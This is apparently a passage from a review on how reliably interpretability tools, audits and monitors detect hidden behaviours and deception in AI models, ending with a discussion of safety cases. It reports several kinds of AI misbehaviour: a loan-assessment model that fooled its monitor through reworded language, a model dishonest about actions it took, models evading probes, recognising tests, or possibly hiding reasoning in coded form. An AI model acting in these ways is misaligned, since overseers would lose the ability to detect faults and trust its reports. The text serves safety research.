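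Entries are programs that run on the organisers' machines without internet access. The organisers keep the 30 test problems private, limit the number of submissions, and require each team to describe its method in a short report. The score is accuracy, the share of items the entry labels correctly. A separate track for models with fewer than ten billion parameters lets teams enter methods that need a lot of computation, such as SAEs.

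The test set may be too small to separate entries with similar accuracy. With at least eight models, 30 problems give about 240 items. For an entry that gets 70% of them right, the standard error is about three percentage points if the items are independent, but about eight if the eight items that share a problem always give the same result. The organisers plan to compare final entries item by item, which should recover some precision.

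A winning entry would not necessarily be a success for interpretability. Each entry gets an hour of computation per problem, so unless the rules forbid it, a team could write its own variants of the problem and run the model on them. This would be a sensible way to check robustness without using the model's internals. The organisers acknowledge they are only assuming that a model's behaviour on the original problem will usually be insufficient.

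### When the investigator is an AI model

Many of these tests now use an AI agent as the investigator, so a score can rise because the agent has improved. To measure this effect, Khan and colleagues gave an agent the already located circuits from 84 of InterpBench's networks and asked it to explain each part and work out the task. For each part, the agent formed a hypothesis, wrote code to test it and tried again if the test failed. With the same procedure, it identified the task in 25% of networks when it ran on a small Qwen model, 63% on GPT-5.4, 75% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 83% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also judged the answers, though using the lower of their two scores limits any bias towards their own.

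Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested agents on research with SAEs. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. It writes sample texts, sees which features they activate and submits one. The score is the average of three parts:

- how strongly the feature activates on the concept relative to other features, compared with a feature that experts chose;
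- how well it separates the concept from similar texts, such as English texts about Portuguese;
- how much steering with it adds the concept to the model's answers, beyond the better of no steering and a random direction.

| Investigator | Overall | Separating the concept | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 85.6 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
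| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The differences between the top three agents are smaller than the variation between runs. The agents' ranking largely followed general ability, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (rank correlation 0.80). The agents were close to the experts at separating concepts but far behind at steering. Some of the experts' features came from public presets for steering, which may account for part of that gap.

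In both studies, the agents struggled most with gathering and interpreting evidence. Tan and colleagues found that agents designed sensible contrasts but often misread the measurements. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually began with reasonable hypotheses, and that most failures came from incomplete tests or code that did not run. People who supervise automated research should therefore check how an agent tested its hypothesis and what it concluded from the result.

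An agent's training data may also include a benchmark's answers. Khan and colleagues left out the two InterpBench networks that do the "Mary and John" name task, because the published circuit might be in an agent's training data. AuditBench may have the same problem, since its 14 planted behaviours are public. If a later agent had been trained on text about them, it would succeed more often without tools, and the measured uplift of every tool could shrink even though the tools had not changed.

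Agents can also tune the tools, as one did with Pando's procedure. This makes it easier to give every method the same effort, but the more versions an agent tries, the more luck inflates the best score. Researchers should report the number of versions tried and score the chosen one on new cases.

### Reporting uplift across investigators

To find out whether a tool's uplift will last, researchers need to test the tool with several agents of different ability. The figures in this table are invented.

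| Investigator | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain | Share of missed cases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 25% |
| Stronger agent | 50% | 65% | 15 points | 30% |
| Strongest agent | 85% | 88% | 3 points | 20% |

The last column divides the gain by the share of cases that the agent missed without the tool. For the weak agent, that is 20/80, or 25%. The gain in points shrinks as agents improve, mostly because there are fewer cases left to find, but the tool still helps agents find at least a fifth of the cases they missed without it. If the strongest agent had stayed at 85% with the tool, the tool would probably only be helping weaker agents find what a better agent can find alone.

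The figure for the strongest agent is also the least certain. On a benchmark of 40 behaviours, a difference of three percentage points is about one behaviour. Once the best agent finds most behaviours without the tool, the organisers need to add harder ones, or the benchmark can no longer show whether the tool helps.

Several other practices make uplift easier to compare over time:

- **Publish the result for every case**, with and without the tool. A later reader can then see which cases the tool gained and lost, and recalculate the uplift on any subset.
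- **Include an agent with open weights.** Companies withdraw older hosted models, but anyone can run an open model again alongside newer agents and link the old results to the new ones.
- **Add a dummy tool** that returns output in the same format from an unrelated model. If it helps as much as the real tool, the gain comes from giving the agent more ideas to try.
- **Name the software around the agent.** Tan and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's models in Codex and the other agents in Cursor, so their scores describe combinations of model and software.

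CHIVE's negative result is more convincing because it held for three predictors. A study that used only Gemini 3.1 Pro would have concluded that the NLA was harmful.

A tool that helps only weaker agents may still be useful, because a cheap agent with the tool might match an expensive one without it. To support that claim, researchers would have to compare the two at the same total cost, including the cost of building the tool.

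## Deciding whether a method is reliable enough

Comparing an audit tool with a baseline shows which is better, but a developer who wants to release a model because an audit found nothing also needs to know how often such audits miss something. On AuditBench, the best tool raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58%, but the agent that used it still failed in 42% of runs. Conversely, a probe that makes more mistakes than a language model may be good enough for its job if a second check catches most of its mistakes.

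To judge whether a method is reliable enough, evaluators have to specify which decision depends on it and what error rate is acceptable for that decision. They also need to estimate the method's error rate on the cases where it will be used, which will probably differ from the test cases.

### From a decision to a tolerable error rate

Suppose a developer can release a model now or delay it for a longer investigation that would find and fix any hidden behaviour. Let *C* be the cost of the delay, *L* the harm from releasing a model with a hidden behaviour, and *p* the probability that this model has one. Releasing now costs *pL* on average, so it is the better choice only if

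p < C / L

If a bad release would do 20 times as much harm as the delay, the developer should release only when *p*, the probability that the release is bad, is below 5%. Both harms are hard to estimate, but any decision to release implies some view of how they compare.

Suppose the developer starts with a 10% chance that the model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit finds a share *s* of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance becomes

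p = 0.10 × (1 − s) / (0.10 × (1 − s) + 0.90)

The chance falls to about 6.7% with the plain AuditBench agent (*s* = 0.355) and to about 4.5% with the best tool (*s* = 0.58). Only the second figure is below the 5% limit, so the better tool would change the decision. If a bad release were 50 times as bad as the delay, the limit would be 2% and neither audit would justify a release, although the comparison between the tools would be the same.

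The estimate of *s* also has to suit the model being audited. The best tool found only about 31% of the behaviours in models trained on example conversations. If a real hidden behaviour were more like those, an audit that found nothing would still leave about a 7.1% chance that the model had one, and the developer should delay the release after all.

Repeating the audit helps only if the repeats fail independently. Three independent clean audits with the best tool would reduce the chance of a missed behaviour to about 0.8%. But if the tool always finds the same 58% of behaviours and never finds the rest, the chance stays at 4.5% however often the developer runs it. Evidence that some behaviours are much easier to find than others suggests that real audits are closer to the second case.

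The calculation also assumes that a clean audit is possible, which it hardly is on AuditBench, because Sheshadri and colleagues asked the agent for up to ten guesses every time. In a real audit, somebody would have to follow up each guess. If the best tool also reported a hidden behaviour in 20% of innocent models, a model with a clean audit would still have about a 5.5% chance of hiding one, and an audit that reported one would be right only about 24% of the time.

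The 10% starting figure is a judgement, since nobody knows how often developers train hidden behaviours into models by accident. It is therefore useful to separate the tool's contribution from the starting figure by writing the calculation in odds, where a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9:

odds after a clean audit = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

If an audit detects a fraction *s* = 0.58 of guilty models and has a false-alarm rate of *f* = 0 on innocent ones, a clean result multiplies the odds that a model is guilty by 0.42. People who disagree about the starting odds can still agree on that factor and check whether their disagreement affects the decision.

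### What a perfect record proves

Suppose a tool finds the planted behaviour in all 56 of 56 independent trials. Its true miss rate could still be about 5%. If the miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ, and the 95% limit is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For *n* = 56 this gives 5.2%. A single miss in 56 trials raises the limit to about 8%.

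AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If a tool that finds a behaviour in one model always finds it in the other three with that behaviour, the benchmark contains 14 independent trials, and a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 19%.

The same formula shows how much testing a decision requires. The table assumes a 10% starting chance and no false alarms.

| Highest acceptable chance after a clean audit | Share of hidden behaviours the audit must find | Independent trials without a miss needed to show it |
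|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 5 |
| 2% | 82% | 15 |
| 1% | 91% | 32 |
| 0.1% | 99.1% | about 330 |

For moderate standards, the numbers in the last column are manageable. A benchmark with 32 really different behaviours could support the 1% standard if a tool existed that found all of them. The 0.1% standard would be very hard to test, because researchers would need hundreds of behaviours that differ from one another as much as they differ from a real one.

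The formula assumes that the next case comes from the same population as the trials, so running more trials doesn't make up for testing on the wrong kind of case. Researchers can roughly estimate how much this matters by tuning the tool without one group of cases, such as one planting method or one family of behaviours, then testing it on that group, and repeating this for each group. The worst result is usually a better guide to an unfamiliar case than the average.

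### Alarms about rare events

When a monitor scans millions of conversations and almost all of them are harmless, most of its alarms can be false even if it is accurate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of real cases, raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 is a real case. A million conversations contain 100 real cases. The detector catches 95 of them and also flags 9,999 harmless conversations, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are correct.

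A comparison that reports only the 95% detection rate and the 1% false positive rate makes this detector look excellent, and it may well beat every baseline. Whether it is reliable enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm sends the conversation to a quick second check, about 10,000 alarms in a million conversations may be acceptable. If each alarm leads the developer to suspend the user's account, about 105 innocent people would lose access for each guilty one.

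If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms would pass both checks, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two detectors trained on similar examples will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

To reach the same accuracy with one detector, a developer would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 9,500. Showing that the detector meets this rate takes roughly 28,500 harmless cases with no false alarms. This is practical for harmful requests, because ordinary traffic supplies as many harmless cases as needed. It's much harder for deception, where researchers have trouble collecting even real cases of deception.

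### The missing examples of deception

All the calculations so far assume that somebody can count hits and misses. This may not be possible for deception, the failure that interpretability researchers most want to detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that this is the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors.

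Their subject is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone else believe something false in order to achieve a goal. Simpler kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery, also matter, but developers can often measure them and train them away. A model that deceives strategically might undermine both the measurement and the training.

The paper borrows a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and can't do otherwise. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs to make the opponent believe something false, and only this kind of deception is strategic. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum, since it may not represent what Alice will believe.

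To tell the levels apart, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour follows the target's beliefs. The paper's example is a dog that whines by the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. The same question arises for a model that learned to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality, so it described the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This fooled the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think the model more likely acquired a habit than planned to conceal anything.

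Role-play causes a second kind of doubt. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scene. In one prompt from MASK, a dataset for measuring honesty, the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it also described its rigid posture and unwavering eyes, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly rated them unrealistic, and rated prompts from real applications much more plausible. When asked who would write a MASK prompt, Gemini very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer.

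A prompt can also change what the model believes, so that its false statements are sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying so under ordinary questioning, and changed its answer only when given convincing contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, the model nearly always gave its real identity once told that it could stop role-playing. A detector that found no deception in the Qwen conversations might therefore be right, even though a researcher who labelled them by comparing the model's statements with the facts would count this as an error.

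Asking the model what it believes works in many ordinary cases. It fails in the cases that matter here, where the model is lying and has a reason to keep lying when questioned.

### What bad labels do to a test

Wrong labels can make a worse detector score higher than a better one. Suppose 100 transcripts are labeled "deceptive", but 40 of them are really role-play. Detector A catches 95% of real deception and never flags role-play, so it flags 57 of the 100. Detector B flags any dramatic false statement, which includes all 40 role-plays and half of the 60 real cases, for a total of 70. B scores higher on this test even though it misses half of the real deception.

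Researchers could keep only the cases they are sure of, but that would leave very few. If a method misses none of ten confirmed cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

Smith and colleagues examine five ways around the problem and think that all of them are useful but not enough alone.

- **Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** These are easier to produce, and a model needs the ability to say them in order to deceive. Researchers would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts as falsehood.
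- **Take the labels from the model's written reasoning.** When a model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is usually clear. But this method labels every unwritten deception as honest, so it can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of words about deception.
- **Train models to deceive.** This is promising, but the questions about motive and belief are much the same for a trained example as for an ordinary model.
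- **Collect cases that occur naturally.** The same questions about motive and belief apply to them.
- **Train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises.** Machine learning has often worked this way, but only examples of complex deception can show whether it has worked here.

Reading a model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable way to detect deception. Today's most sophisticated examples of deception depend on the model reasoning in text. Later models may be able to carry out complex deception without writing out their reasoning, or they may write it in a coded form or reason in vectors instead.

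Natural examples have become easier to find since that paper appeared. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. Researchers had lacked cases like this one, which arose in a frontier model without anyone planting it.

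A false report about an action is not enough to label a model deceptive, because the report may be a bluff, a habit that training rewarded, or a mistake about what happened. Researchers could help distinguish these by telling the model that the user can see a complete log of its actions. If the model kept making the same false reports, a habit or a mistake would be more likely. If it stopped, it would seem to be taking the user's beliefs into account. But it might also stop because the mention of a log reminds it to check, so researchers would need to try several variations of the test before using such cases to score a deception detector.

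A method that passes every test can still fail once developers train models against it. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions probes that models learn to evade.

### How much to ask of interpretability

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems. Neel Nanda argued that year that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one of several layers of defence.

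The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses. A tool that found most problems, say 60%, would be very valuable to a developer repairing a model, since each confirmed finding is something to fix. It would provide weak evidence that a model is safe, because a clean audit would lower a 10% chance of a hidden behaviour only to about 4.3%. How much Amodei's goal would achieve therefore depends on which problems the tool still misses, and these could include strategic deception.

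The best argument for asking more of interpretability is that a sufficiently capable schemer would be very hard to tell from an honest model by its outputs. Some researchers conclude that only a method that looks inside the model can detect it. Nanda, Smith and Chughtai report this argument and do not refute it, but they add that a detector might work without researchers being able to show that it works. Even if looking inside is the only approach with a chance against such a model, that would not tell a developer how far to trust the result.

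The other layers have the same problem. Smith and colleagues note that their objections also apply to methods that only question the model. A developer who combines a probe, an interrogation and a monitor of written reasoning doesn't know the error rate of any of them on strategic deception, and has to hope that they fail on different cases.

If three layers of safeguards each miss 20% of cases independently, only 0.8% of cases get past all three. But if there is also a 5% chance that a case defeats all three together, for example because the model has recognised that it is under observation, the combined miss rate rises to about 5.8%. Adding more layers with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

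An extra safety check has to find cases that the other checks miss. A tool that finds 35% of all hidden behaviours might find half of those that the earlier checks missed, or none of them, and its average success rate does not show which. Researchers could find out by running the existing checks first and testing the new method only on the models that pass. On AuditBench, this would mean scoring an interpretability tool only on the behaviours that the black-box tools failed to find. A tool that did worse overall could do better on this test.

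Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability, and warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. They describe interpretability as one methodology among many. The danger is greatest if a developer drops a dull check in favour of an impressive explanation. Suppose a developer replaces a behavioural audit that finds 70% of hidden behaviours with an interpretability audit that finds 58%. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden behaviour would be 4.5% instead of 3.2%. The developer might still feel safer, because the new audit comes with an account of what the model was thinking.

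### Interpretability evidence in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. An error rate is meaningful in a safety case because the argument shows what depends on it.

*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how a developer could build a safety case for an AI system. The developer divides the system into subsystems, such as an AI agent together with a classifier that monitors its outputs. For each subsystem, the developer identifies the ways it could cause an unacceptable outcome without meaningful help from the others, and argues that the probability of this is acceptably low. Finally, the developer considers how the subsystems might cause such an outcome together.

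Interpretability evidence would support particular claims inside this structure. The table gives three that current methods could plausibly address.

| Claim | Interpretability evidence | What could make it wrong | Evidence of another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no hidden aim that the tests missed | Clean audits with tools that read activations | Misses on aims unlike any planted one | Behavioural audits by a separate team |
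| The model's good test results do not depend on its recognising tests | Little change when researchers suppress test awareness | The vector did not remove the awareness | Realistic tests that the model does not recognise |
| The monitor will catch dangerous requests | A probe's measured error rates | New kinds of attack | Classifiers, human review and outside attackers |

The third claim is the easiest to support, because experts can label requests. The first is the hardest, because it is a claim that something is absent, and nobody has a set of naturally occurring hidden aims to measure how often a method misses them.

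Interpretability can defeat a safety case more easily than it can support one. If an auditor finds a hidden aim and confirms it by other means, the case fails, even if the tool usually misses such aims. This suggests that developers could usefully attack their own safety cases with fairly unreliable methods, so long as they don't count every failed attack as strong support.

The context in the definition matters too. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first decide which parts of the world belong to the system. They then argue that the system is safe under stated conditions, called the operational design domain, and usually only for intended use. For example, they do not have to show that a car is safe in a strange scenario it wasn't designed for. Long doubts that these methods carry over easily to highly capable AI, because applying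 them immediately raises hard scientific questions.

A hidden behaviour with a rare trigger may appear only in a situation that nobody listed among the conditions. An interpretability method would be particularly useful if it could detect the behaviour without the trigger, because it would then give evidence about situations outside the list. AuditBench includes a small version of this problem, a behaviour that appears only when a user claims to work at Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped the agent find it.

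### What the developers now ask for

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI says that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

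The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes guidelines that cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply to reinforcement learning but not to deployment. Several of them depend on the kinds of measurement that interpretability methods try to provide. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. They should also run live monitoring with high recall, meaning it misses few real cases, and an alert system that can pause a run automatically.

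High recall is hard to combine with automatic pauses when real cases are rare, because most alarms are false. The detector from the earlier calculation would pause training about 10,000 times to catch 95 real cases. A developer could pause automatically only when two different checks confirm an alarm, and have people review the other alarms. The safety case would then need error rates for the combined checks, measured on training transcripts rather than ordinary conversations.

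The threshold for test recognition raises the labelling problem again. Outputs can show how often a model mentions a test, but estimating how often it suspects one without mentioning it requires an internal measure, and Anthropic's measures of this have disagreed with one another. A model might fall below or above a threshold of, say, 5% depending on whether the developer used a probe or a verbalizer. OpenAI's guidelines also say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide it. It would make sense to protect internal measures in the same way.

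Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it fully carried out the guidelines. He does not think they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he distrusts listing risks one by one. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if something prevented it or the model strategically abandoned it. An abandoned attempt may leave no trace in the model's outputs, so his definition would give methods that examine the model's internals a larger role.

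By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and said that a model needed a safety review before moving to the next stage of development. It describes several layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead directly to harm. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. It also measures how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If monitors became less reliable on later models, the safety case would need a replacement for them, and methods that read activations are an obvious candidate. Their error rates would then matter much more than they do while the written reasoning is readable.

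Anthropic has more experience writing such arguments about misalignment. Its safety-case sketches from 2024 gave no explicit probability bounds, because different lines of research could lead to very different degrees of confidence. Anthropic wrote that none of the sketches fully succeeded in addressing the risk of sabotage. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman describes a later attempt for a deployed model. His team identified nine pathways to harm and defended a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. For each pathway, the team then wrote a couple of pages explaining how the evidence together showed that the risk was low.

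This form suits interpretability evidence because a modest finding can support a modest claim, but it makes the overall conclusion harder to judge. If each of nine pathways had a 1% chance of leading to serious harm, the overall chance could be as high as 9%. If a conclusion depended on 30 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 74%. Claims that back one another up are much safer than claims that all have to be true, so readers need to know which kind each one is.

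In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic used an informal version of the clean-audit calculation to infer from its alignment assessment that severe and pervasive misalignment was unlikely. The strength of that inference depends on how likely such misalignment was before the assessment and how often the assessment would miss it. Limiting the claim to pervasive misalignment strengthens the inference, because a fault that affects much of a model's behaviour gives auditors many chances to notice it.

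A developer could estimate the missing figure on the model it intends to release. It would plant different hidden behaviours in, say, 32 copies, leave another 30 unchanged, and give all 62 to auditors who don't know which are which. Finding all 32 would support the 1% standard in the table above. No false alarms on the unchanged copies would put the false-alarm rate below about 10%, provided the original model had no hidden behaviour. Because the unchanged copies are all the same model, the developer would get a better estimate of the false-alarm rate by including other models that earlier audits had cleared. The exercise would be expensive and would not establish how reliably the tool finds behaviours that nobody planted. But it would test the tool on the model to be released, with the auditors who would use it, long before the developer had to decide on release.

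Long notes that safety assurance lasts from the start of development until the system goes out of use. An error rate measured on one model may not hold after further training, so a safety case should list the changes that would require the developer to measure it again.

A developer should say, before examining a model, which internal findings would stop its release. Natural-language autoencoders often state things that are false, so a developer who sees an alarming description can always dismiss it as an error. The same developer may be tempted to treat a clean set of descriptions as reassurance. If the developer would ignore alarming descriptions, clean ones should not count as evidence of safety. Outsiders can check this only if they can see the rule the developer wrote down before looking.
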